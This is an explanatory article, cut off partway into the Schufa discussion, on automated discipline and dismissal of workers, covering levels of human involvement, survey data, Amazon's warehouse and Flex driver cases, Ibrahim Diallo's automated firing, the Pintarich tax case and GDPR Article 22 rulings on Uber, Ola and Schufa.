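# Automated discipline and dismissal: what counts as a decision, and why software vendors require a human to make it

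## How a score becomes a dismissal

Automated discipline and dismissal is the use of software to help decide, or to decide outright, whether an employer warns, demotes, suspends or dismisses a worker. It is part of a wider practice, algorithmic management, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* as the full or partial automation of work that human managers used to do. The tools need not involve artificial intelligence. They developed alongside ride-hailing and delivery platforms, which collect data on their workers and direct them by algorithm. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez et al., 2025) shows that they have since spread well into transport, finance, retail and health care.

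An *adverse action* is a step that worsens a worker's position: a warning, fine, demotion, suspension, dismissal or deactivation (closing or suspending a platform worker's account). An *automated decision system*, or ADS, is software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement about people. *SB 947* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reproduces a nearly identical definition from California's Government Code. That definition matters because California now requires human oversight when employers use such software to fire or discipline workers, as ITPro reported in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

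A *score* is a number or rank that describes a worker and by itself changes nothing about the job. A *recommendation* names an action to take, such as "issue final warning". A *default action* is an action the software carries out unless a person stops it.

The definition of an ADS includes the phrase "assist or replace", so it covers both a chart that a manager glances at and a program that dismisses people automatically. Calling something an ADS therefore does not indicate how much of the dismissal the software performed.

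### From the scanner log to the letter

The process from a worker's shift to a dismissal has six steps: data, score, threshold, recommendation, approval and execution. In a hypothetical warehouse, handheld scanners log every item a worker picks and every pause between items (data). A model converts a week of the log into a number from 0 to 100 (score). The employer sets the minimum at 85 and treats three consecutive weeks below it as grounds for dismissal (threshold). Software or a supervisor proposes an action (recommendation), someone with authority agrees to it (approval), and the letter goes out and the worker's badge and login stop working (execution).

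One worker in this warehouse has just scored 82, below the line for the third week running.

Whether a score of 82 leads to dismissal depends on the employer's cutoff. If the cutoff were 80, she would be in good standing with the same picks and pauses. Some commercial products let the employer set the cutoff. One is Harver, a hiring platform that the California committee describes, which scores and ranks job candidates by predicted fit. Other products stop at the ranking. WorkTime monitors office workers' computers and ranks the workers by productivity and distraction, for a leaderboard or a manager's dashboard.

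An error in the data can pass uncorrected through every later step. The committee cites a case from a 2022 White House document, in which a company put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to rate drivers' safety. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and drivers wrongly lost a bonus. Even if the threshold is sensible and the bonus rule is fair, a driver in such a case loses the money unless someone checks the footage before the company withholds the bonus.

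### One score, five arrangements

The employer can connect the worker's 82 to her job in at least five ways.

- **A.** The score appears on a dashboard. Her manager may look at it or not.
- **B.** The software flags her, by putting her name on a list of people below the line. It proposes no action.
- **C.** The software drafts a dismissal letter. Nothing goes out until the manager signs.
- **D.** The software drafts the same letter and sends it after 24 hours unless the manager objects.
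- **E.** The software sends the letter and revokes her access at once. The manager finds out afterwards.

The scoring model can be identical in all five cases, applying the same formula to the same scanner log and returning the same 82. An engineer auditing the model for accuracy or bias would write the same report each time, and nobody could tell from it whether software dismisses people at this warehouse.

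A through E differ in a small piece of logic that runs after the score. Under E, a score below 85 for three weeks in a row is enough to dismiss a worker. Under D, the same scores lead to dismissal unless someone objects. Under C, they lead to dismissal only if someone signs. Under A and B, they don't trigger a dismissal, and a manager who wants one has to start it.

Under both C and D, the manager sees the same letter and has the same power to stop it. D's letter is a default action because it takes effect if the manager does nothing, while C's does not. Suppose 100 workers meet condition *R* in a month and the manager has time for 30 of the files. The other 70 keep their jobs under C, at least for now, but lose them under D without anyone at the company having read their files.

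Engineers have had terms for these arrangements since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that ignores the human. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints their list, and three of its levels almost exactly match arrangements in the warehouse. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves (C), gives the human a limited time to veto it (D), or acts and then informs the human (E). Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later refined the scheme by dividing the work into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Arrangement A automates the first two stages, and E automates all four.

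Shneiderman calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting". It has only one dimension, so any gain in automation counts as a loss of human control. He would rather measure the two separately and aim for both. The warehouse example gives him some support, because two employers using arrangement C can give their managers very different amounts of control and still be at the same level on the 1978 scale. One might automate the scoring completely and still give the manager the raw scanner log, an hour for each case and the authority to reject the letter. Another might give a manager 200 letters on a Friday afternoon.

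### Cause, decision and answerability

Someone who says "the algorithm fired her" may be complaining about what caused the dismissal, whether any person decided it, or who is accountable for it. An employer can answer one of these complaints honestly without addressing the others.

The first question is whether the software caused the dismissal. It did if a different output, say 86 instead of 82, would have left the worker in her job. That is clearly true under E. It can also be true under A, where a manager opens the dashboard, sees the 82 and dismisses her because of it. But it is false under A if the manager had already decided to dismiss her over a quarrel and the score only gave him a more presentable reason. The involvement of a manager or the software is therefore not enough to establish whether the software caused the dismissal.

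It is harder to establish whether a person decided. A *human decision-maker* has the authority, information and time to reach a different result, and answers for that result. Under E, no such person decided this worker's case. Someone chose the number 85 and the three weeks, perhaps a year earlier, but they were setting a rule and didn't know she existed. Under D, the manager's silence could mean that he studied the file and agreed, or that he never saw it, and the system's log may look the same either way. Under C, a person at least signs, but people can sign without reading (*rubber-stamping*), and they also tend to follow a machine's output against other evidence (*automation bias*).

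Arrangement A doesn't guarantee that a person decides either. Suppose the staff handbook requires managers to dismiss anyone who spends three weeks below 85. The software only displays the score, but the manager who copies it into a form has about as much say over the outcome as the manager under E, because the employer has put the automatic rule in the handbook instead of the code. The letters A to E describe what the software does. Whether a person decided also depends on what the manager was free to do and what she looked at before acting.

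Answerability concerns who must explain the dismissal, reverse it if it was wrong, and pay for the harm. In the warehouse, the employer is the natural candidate under all five arrangements, since it chose the threshold and how to connect it to the letter. The *vendor*, which supplies the software, may also be partly answerable, for instance if it wrote the scoring formula or shipped the product with the 24-hour timer already switched on. An employer can be answerable for a dismissal that no individual there ever considered, which is one reason to keep this question separate from the previous one. Among managers in the OECD's survey whose firms use algorithmic management, 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong. This was the most common concern, just ahead of being unable to follow the tools' logic, at 27%.

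### How common the practice is

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports the broadest international survey of employers, covering more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%.

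The OECD attributes these high totals to the breadth of the definition. The researchers listed fifteen uses, and a firm counted if it had just one, such as allocating shifts by software or collecting data on workers without processing it. The number of uses per firm varies more than the totals suggest. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76% of American managers said their firms provided tools for ten or more of the fifteen uses, while European firms most often had three to five.

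Only one of the fifteen uses, sanctioning poor performance, bears directly on discipline. Across all the countries, 14% of firms had adopted a tool for it, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. The American figure is probably much higher, since about 90% of firms there had at least one evaluation tool, compared with 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. No one can sort the 14% into arrangements A to E, because the OECD's definition covers both partial and full automation. A tool that drafts a warning for a manager to sign counts the same as one that issues the warning itself.

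Workers report much less of this than managers do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in all 27 EU member states in 2024 and 2025, and asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers typically do. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that 24% of workers received their shifts this way and 12% appeared on an automatic ranking against their colleagues. 7% said that a system could automatically cancel or suspend their shifts if their rating fell below a minimum. This last share was 16% in Spain and 1% in Finland.

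That 7% is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring arrangement E, in which a score that crosses a threshold leads to an adverse action with little or no human involvement. But losing a shift is less serious than losing a job, and the workers were describing what could happen to them, not necessarily what had happened. Employers collect data automatically far more often than they use a score to trigger action automatically. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), software automatically monitors the working hours of 37% of EU workers.

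Managers' and workers' answers differ partly because an employer survey counts a company with one tool once, whether it uses the tool on ten workers or ten thousand. The same gap appears in the United States, where the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) surveyed nearly 1,300 workers and found that about a third reported automated management of their tasks and schedules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) concludes that most current applications assist managers and do not fully automate their decisions.

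Weaker surveys have produced much more dramatic figures on how many managers ask AI whom to dismiss. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports an online poll of 1,342 American managers in June 2025, which the résumé site commissioned from the polling platform Pollfish. The poll included only people aged 25 or over with a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree. Among managers who used AI to manage people, 64% used it for terminations. Since 65% of the sample used AI at work and 94% of those used it for decisions about their staff, that is about 39% of all the managers polled.

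The claim that one manager in five lets AI decide alone comes from the same poll. Among managers who use AI to manage people, 5% said they let it decide alone all the time and 16% said often, but the question covered decisions in general, not dismissals specifically. Supporters of California's bill told legislators that 20% of such managers let AI make final decisions with no human input, and left out the word "often". *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers for Law and the Workplace, was more guarded and opened with "If a recent survey is to be believed".

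*3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a newer poll with an even narrower sample. ResumeTemplates.com paid for the online Pollfish survey of 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. In the survey, 59% said they use AI to help decide layoffs, and 43% said they have at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review. Only managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff could take part, so neither percentage represents managers in general. The answers also seem inconsistent, since 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, which would require reading it first.

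It is also unclear what these respondents meant by letting AI decide. In the Resume Builder poll, 53% of the managers who used AI named ChatGPT as their main tool, and most of the rest named Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini. A manager who consults a general-purpose chatbot usually still has to write to the worker and close the account. Many managers who said AI made the decision were probably following its advice, which is closer to arrangement C than to E.

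## Dismissals issued by software: Amazon's warehouses and the contractor Ibrahim Diallo

The best-known description of software dismissing people without a manager's involvement came from a lawyer for Amazon. In 2018 a worker whom Amazon had dismissed from its Baltimore warehouse complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects American workers who act together over their working conditions. The lawyer replied in a signed letter. Lecher (2019) reported its contents in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*, an article for the technology site The Verge.

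### The Baltimore letter

At the warehouse, Amazon tracked each worker's *rate*, which was her output measured against a target using Amazon's own formula, and her *time off task*, which built up when she stopped scanning packages. Amazon changed the targets only when more than 75% of a site's workers were meeting them, as Human Resources Online reported, and it put the bottom 5% on a training plan.

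Workers who fell short received warnings. In passages that the NZ Herald quoted, the lawyer wrote that the system generated a termination notice once a worker had two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, within a rolling 12 months. She wrote that it generated both the warnings and the terminations "without input from supervisors".

Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the site in this way between August 2017 and September 2018, according to the local news site Technical.ly. A spokesperson confirmed the number to Business Insider but said the workers had "turned over" for productivity reasons. The Verge estimated that Amazon was dismissing more than a tenth of the site's staff each year for productivity reasons alone.

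The lawyer had a reason to stress the automation. The worker claimed that Amazon had fired them for complaining to human resources about a rude manager, and the law can protect such a complaint. If software applied the same rule to everyone, the manager's grudge could not have caused the dismissal. So the lawyer described the criteria as "entirely objective", attached a list of others dismissed, and pointed out that the manager could not change the production rates.

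Once the letter was public, Amazon had the opposite incentive. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated employees. It said the outside lawyer had made a mistake and that it was trying to correct the record with the labour board. The board never ruled on which description was right, because the worker withdrew the complaint. The docket that fits the case, the NLRB's *Amazon, Inc* (2018), lists the charge on 1 August and the approval of the withdrawal on 13 September.

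The lawyer's letter also describes the worker's own history, which is better evidence than either statement. The system generated three termination notices for the worker. The worker appealed against the first and won, and Amazon provided retraining instead. The second came around Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale, when the warehouse was at its busiest. Someone decided that it "was not a good week to terminate" and let the notice expire. Amazon dismissed the worker after the third.

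A termination notice that expires when nobody acts on it takes effect only if somebody delivers it, as under arrangement C, where a manager must sign. The warnings seem to have worked more like arrangement D, in which the document goes out unless someone objects. According to KUOW, managers asked workers about their absences each day and could stop the system from sending a warning if the answer satisfied them. Saying that the system "generates a termination notice" is consistent with all of this, and is a weaker claim than saying it "dismisses" workers. But this is one worker's file, and Amazon may have handled the other 300 or so with less thought.

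### A power to override and a duty to decide

Amazon's lawyer also wrote that managers could override the notices "if a policy was applied incorrectly". Much of the process is automated even with this override, though news reports mostly treated it as qualifying the claim of automation.

Suppose a worker's rate drops for three weeks after her father dies, and the drop brings her sixth warning. The scanner counted correctly and all six warnings are valid, so the policy has worked as written, and a manager who follows the lawyer's description has no grounds for an override. He can correct errors in applying the rule, but he can't consider whether she should lose her job under it.

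A manager with a power to override a dismissal can leave a worker's file unopened without breaking any instruction. A duty to decide requires him to open the file, hear her explanation and reach a conclusion before she can be dismissed. An employer could describe either one as a human able to stop the machine, but they differ as arrangements D and C do, because only a duty to decide keeps her in her job while her file is unread.

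The Prime Day episode suggests that managers at the Baltimore warehouse had more freedom than the lawyer described. Nobody had misapplied the policy that week, but someone set the notice aside because the warehouse needed staff for the sale. A person who can do that could presumably also set aside a notice because of a bereavement.

Amazon's instructions for another warehouse come much closer to a duty. *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), an undated internal Amazon guide that the legal campaign group Foxglove put online, covers time off task at the Staten Island site in New York. Near the end of each shift, every manager runs a tool that adds up gaps of five minutes or more, and finds the "top offender" on the team. The manager must then hold a "seek to understand" conversation with that worker and deduct any time when a real obstacle kept them from working. The remaining minutes determine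 the penalty.

| Time off task | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 30 to 59 minutes, first time in 12 months | First written warning |
| 60 to 119 minutes in one day, or 30 to 59 minutes while on a first warning | Final written warning |
| 2 hours or more in one day, or 30 minutes or more while on a final warning | Termination |

The guide's template subtracts 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each of two paid breaks, so a worker with a clean record and 110 minutes of gaps is left with 64 and gets a final warning. If she tells the manager that her scanner was broken for 10 of those minutes, and he believes her, the total falls to 54 and she gets a first warning instead. But if she was already on a final warning, she would be dismissed at either total.

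The software in this procedure only flags people, so it belongs under arrangement B. Managers write the notice, and for a final warning or a termination they must also involve human resources, meet the worker in an office and take a written statement. Workers with 90 days' service can appeal to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of colleagues. The written procedure requires a person to act at every stage, although the table of minutes leaves that person little to decide except how much time to deduct.

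The volume of notices raises doubts about how carefully managers did this. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) drew on documents Amazon disclosed in a different labour-board case. In the year to April 2020, the company issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" (warnings, suspensions and dismissals), or around 36 a day, at its Staten Island site, which had about 5,300 employees. A site in Robbinsville, New Jersey, issued more than 15,000 with about 4,200 workers, while one in North Haven, Connecticut, issued just over 5,000 with 4,800. Such large differences between similar warehouses suggest that local managers had some influence over who received a notice.

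Individual notices in the same files still look mechanical. A worker in Carteret, New Jersey, received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for six minutes off task earlier in the same shift. Another worker at the site had beaten his target for weeks, but when he slipped to 164 items an hour against a target of about 175, management warned him that he could lose his job. Someone considering his whole record would probably have overlooked the drop.

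### What Amazon changed, and its Flex drivers

Amazon told Reuters that these write-ups did not reflect its current policies. In June 2021 it had announced that it would average time off task over a longer, unspecified period before approaching a worker. It also acknowledged that some managers had disciplined workers they should have coached. Averaging helps a worker who has one bad shift, but it does not settle who must consider a dismissal once the average is too high.

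Warnings continued to lead to dismissals after the change. When Amazon dismissed two union organisers at Staten Island in 2022, it told reporters that one of them, Dutchin, had missed productivity goals and received five warnings since the previous summer. Fortune (2022) reported that the other, Cusick, suspected the company's automated human resources system had made an arbitrary decision. Amazon disputed his version and said its staff had contacted him and extended his leave.

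Legislators have also regulated warehouse quotas. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what their quotas are and what may happen if they miss them. It also prohibits quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks or using the bathroom. New York passed a similar law, which took effect in 2023. These laws regulate quotas but not the approval of dismissals, so an employer with a lawful, disclosed quota could still automate everything that happens after a worker misses it.

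Amazon's Flex drivers, contractors who deliver packages in their own cars, reported less human contact than its warehouse workers. In Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), drivers said that algorithms had terminated them by email even when they had done nothing wrong. They had ten days to appeal, but according to The Batch, an AI newsletter, drivers and anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the replies also seemed automated and that appeals rarely succeeded. A driver who lost an appeal could pay $200 for arbitration.

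If the drivers are right, this is arrangement E, where the software acts first and people find out afterwards. An Amazon spokesperson told The Batch that human managers review the drivers the system flags and that no algorithm makes the final decision, which would make it B or C. A driver who receives only an email can't tell which it is. The appeal doesn't show which account is right either, because it begins after the driver has lost the work. It also makes the driver responsible for getting a person's attention, whereas a review before the email would make Amazon responsible for that.

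### Ibrahim Diallo's inactive status

In all of these cases, someone at Amazon at least wanted to dismiss workers who fell below a certain standard, whereas the software developer Ibrahim Diallo lost his job though nobody intended it.

Diallo's key card stopped working eight months into a three-year contract with a company in a Los Angeles skyscraper, according to his blog post, as recounted in BusinessCloud's *I was fired by a machine and my bosses couldn't stop it* (2018). He assumed the card was worn out, and his manager promised to order another. He then found himself logged out of his work system, and a colleague told him that the word "Inactive" appeared beside his name. After lunch he waited ten minutes for a co-worker to let him back in. His recruiter then told him she had received an email saying his contract was over, and promised to sort it out, according to the news report in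 Freethought Blogs' *HAL has entered the building* (2018).

She couldn't. More of his accounts closed, and eventually security staff escorted him out of the building while his managers, who wanted him to stay, looked for a way to stop the process. Diallo later learned that a former manager, who was himself leaving the company, had not renewed Diallo's contract in its computer system. The system treated the contract as finished and started its routine for departing workers, in which each completed step set off the next.

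The Independent described Diallo as "allegedly" fired by a machine, and some caution is fair, since the story comes from him. But nothing in his account requires advanced technology. It involves a lapsed record with a list of instructions attached, and no performance score or threshold.

This is an unusually pure example of arrangement E, although it resembles D in that the manager could have prevented the dismissal, here by renewing the record rather than by objecting. But a manager under D receives a letter with a name on it. Diallo's former manager received no such prompt, and by the time his new manager knew about the problem, Diallo had already lost his access.

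People took part throughout Diallo's dismissal, but none of them had decided to dismiss him. A recruiter passed on the email and guards walked him to the door, each acting on a message that seemed to come from someone with the authority to send it.

Slashdot's *The Man Who Was Fired By a Machine* quotes Diallo's conclusion that "there needs to be a way for humans to take over" when a machine makes a mistake. Such a power to override would have shortened his trouble, but nobody would have known to use it until he had been locked out. Requiring a person to make the decision would have protected him better, because someone at the company would have had to conclude that his contract should end, and nobody there thought it should.

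### Whether an unintended result is a decision

It seems odd to say that the company decided to dismiss Diallo, but equally odd to say that it didn't dismiss him. The Federal Court of Australia faced the same difficulty over a tax bill in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The case concerned a letter that a computer wrote from a template and that the responsible official never read.

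Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, agreed by telephone that Pintarich could pay the tax itself by the end of January 2015. According to his own note, Celantano also said the office would consider the interest separately. He then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest.

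Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later demanded a further A$344,604.90, and after more correspondence it cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had no power to do this, because the letter had already recorded a decision to waive the rest.

All three judges thought his was the natural reading of the letter, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was the outward expression, but Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. There was therefore no decision, and the office was free to make one later.

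The judges took the test from an earlier refugee case, in which a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind and the only issue was whether he had made the result final. In his dissent, Kerr accepted that the test describes how people usually decide, but objected to using it here. He thought this way of deciding "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. At least one Australian statute, on the registration of business names, expressly allows a computer program to make decisions for an agency.

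Kerr's other argument doesn't depend on automation. If a typist had made an error in a letter Celantano dictated, and he had signed it without checking, nobody would let the tax office disown the letter by pointing to what he had meant. Kerr would have asked instead whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. This test still excludes some documents (he gave the example of a tax demand from a dog catcher), but it stops an authority from disowning its letters by producing evidence of what an official privately thought.

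The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and that people might find it harder to rely on official letters, but said the facts were unusual and unlikely to recur often. Kerr doubted that, and he seems to be right for any organisation that produces letters by template. Pintarich tried to appeal, but the High Court refused to hear the case in October 2018 because it saw too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

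The case is about a public official's power under a tax statute, so it doesn't govern how a private company ends a contract, and the majority accepted that their test may not suit every issue. If the test is applied by analogy, though, no one had decided to dismiss Diallo, because the email and the disabled key card were outward expressions of a conclusion that nobody had reached.

That answer could have helped or hurt Diallo. Pintarich's letter was in his favour, and he lost because he couldn't hold the tax office to it without a decision behind it. A dismissal letter goes against the worker, so Diallo could have argued that his contract had never ended and that the company owed him for the days he was locked out. But where the law gives workers a right to challenge a *decision*, an employer could reply that it hadn't made one. Under Kerr's approach, the employer couldn't make that argument,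 because anyone watching the guards walk Diallo out would have understood that the company had dismissed him. The company would have to defend the dismissal or reverse it.

The test is harder to apply to a manager who approves forty termination notices in ten minutes without reading them. The trial judge in *Pintarich* required deliberation, assessment or analysis, and by that standard the manager probably made no decision about any of the forty workers. The appeal judges spoke more loosely of reaching a conclusion through a mental process. The manager did conclude that the notices should go out, whereas Celantano never reached a conclusion about the interest. But neither judge in the majority specified how much thought a conclusion takes. European courts have instead asked how heavily the outcome depended on the software.

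## Uber and Ola drivers, the Schufa ruling and the European test of a decision

These courts apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) split this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have one of those two kinds of effect (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023).

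A dismissal easily meets the third condition, because it ends a contract. It is less clear whether a warning does. A first written warning may have no immediate consequence for the worker, but at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse the sixth in a year produced a termination notice. An automatic sixth warning would therefore probably affect a worker significantly, though an automatic first one might not.

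If all three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision even if the worker hasn't objected. There are three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

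An employer covered by one of those two exceptions could therefore let software dismiss an employee and have a person review the case only if the employee asks. Few employers could rely on either exception, though. European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer has so much power over them. They also accept automation as necessary for a contract only if no less intrusive method would work, and having a manager read the file would usually work.

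### When a reviewer counts

An employer could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by having a person click "approve" on everything. The EU's data protection regulators, acting jointly as the Article 29 Working Party, anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines and wrote that a company can't escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Zwenneblog (2022), a set of Dutch lecture slides, summarizes this as a rule that the human's role may not be merely symbolic.

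Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, had told the regulators that their draft required too little. It argued that reviewing all the inputs and outputs isn't always feasible with machine learning, and wouldn't prove meaningful human involvement anyway. It said the system itself must also be open to interpretation and audit. In the warehouse, a manager might have the whole scanner log and the score of 82 and still be unable to tell why the model didn't return 86.

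Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has applied the idea to discipline at work. One example in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* is a worker who is warned for lateness after the clocking-in system flags her. The ICO doesn't regard this as solely automated, because a human resources manager reviewed the attendance data before deciding to issue the warning. In another example, which the ICO does regard as solely automated, software sets a factory worker's pay for each shift directly from his measured productivity.

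The lateness example assumes that the manager's review was real. An employer will claim that it was, and a court has to decide whether that is true. A survey of the case law by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, found that processing can count as "solely automated" even when a human is involved. The best-known dispute over this concerned Uber.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

A group of British drivers and one from Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. They also sued Ola, a ride-hailing company whose parent is based in Bangalore. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who won a landmark case in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021, led the legal action, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021).

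One of the three cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber told all four that the decision was final. But *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, points out that only Uber's message to the third driver described the conduct that led to the closure.

Uber's software looks for fraud by applying a large set of rules to trip records. One rule, which Uber later explained to a Dutch court, compared the number of trips a driver had completed in a given period with the number of cancelled trips for which he had collected a fee. One driver had collected so many cancellation fees in a short time that the rule signalled possible fraud. He might have been accepting trips he never meant to drive, or many of his passengers might not have turned up. The ratio would be the same in both cases, so someone has to find out which happened.

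Uber said that signals of possible fraud went to a specialised team, EMEA Operational Risk, whose members investigated the facts using internal protocols and their own experience, and could confirm or rule out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that Uber closed an account only after two members of the team agreed. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, explains that in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, so the closures weren't solely automated.

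The court had little evidence except Uber's own description. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, points to the Dutch rule on uncontested statements, under which a civil court treats one party's claim as established if the other party doesn't properly dispute it. Drivers who had been locked out of the app had never seen the office involved, so they were poorly placed to dispute what had happened there.

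In a separate case that year, it was Uber that didn't contest the claims. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court found the dismissals to be solely automated and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts. The same court reached opposite results in the two cases, but we can learn very little from them about how the reviewers worked.

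### Why the appeal court called the review symbolic

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding in Uber's favour. It held that the review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had assisted the drivers. The court therefore found that the closures were solely automated and that Uber had breached Article 22.

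Several facts counted against Uber:

- The risk team worked remotely from Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes.
- Uber gave the judges no examples or figures to support its account of the review.
- Three of the four drivers received messages that didn't say what they had done.

The lack of contact is probably the most serious of these. A reviewer who never speaks to the driver has only the trip records, which the software has already processed, and can't learn about the passengers who failed to appear. Even Amazon's guide for Staten Island, which set mechanical penalties, told managers to ask the worker for an explanation first. The vague messages are weaker evidence, since a company may have a good reason not to tell a suspected fraudster how it caught him, but they left the drivers with nothing specific to answer.

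Uber might have proved meaningful review with figures showing how often its team disagreed with the software. If the software had sent the team 1,000 signals in a month and the team had closed 400 accounts, that would show that the reviewers often disagreed with it, whatever they did in these four cases. If they had closed 990, Uber would have needed other evidence that they were doing more than confirming the output. The ruling establishes that a company can't prove meaningful review just by describing its procedure, even one that requires two people to agree. It doesn't establish that nobody in Kraków read the files.

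The Australian judges in *Pintarich* found no decision where the official hadn't thought about the matter. Under Article 22, there can still be a decision when nobody thinks about the case, and the law prohibits such a decision. An employer that argued "no one here really decided to dismiss her" before a court in Amsterdam would lose because of that argument.

The drivers also wanted to know how the software had assessed them. The appeal court held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

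### Ola's deductions and Uber's ratings

In the Ola case, the district court found in 2021 that an entirely automated system had made deductions from one driver's earnings, according to LatestLaws, a legal news site. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge it was the first time a court had found workers subject to automated decision-making under Article 22.

So an adverse action can fall under the article without ending the job. It is less clear how small the action can be. In another ruling the same day, the district court held that the way Uber's software matches drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly. The Court of Appeal took a broader view two years later. Lomas (2023), in *The Netherlands*, an article first published by TechCrunch, reported that the court counted the allocation of rides, the calculation of prices and Ola's "fraud probability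 scores" as automated decisions. A single ride matters little to a driver, but the allocation of rides over a month determines most of what he earns. The foundation WIE International is now bringing a collective action in the Netherlands on that basis, over the allocation of rides and the automatic setting of drivers' pay.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest penalty so far, over decisions that no human had reviewed. A French human rights association had complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, describes two practices in which it found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they had flagged for possible fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

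Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021. Vimal (2026), in the trade publication Just Auto, reports that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber says it dropped the policies years ago.

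The two sides disagree about the facts of permanent deactivation, but Uber defends the suspensions mainly on the ground that they were short. That defence may be weak, because a suspended driver earns nothing from the app until Uber restores his access, and a later review can restore his account without making the original suspension a human decision.

### Schufa and the score as a decision

In all these cases, one company both produced the software's output and acted on it. Schufa only produces scores. It estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing her with people who have similar characteristics, and sends the result to lenders.

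OQ, as the court calls her, was refused a loan after Schufa gave the lender negative information about her. She asked Schufa what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

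The CJEU answered yes on 7 December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as its first opportunity to interpret the article. The judges considered the three conditions in order.

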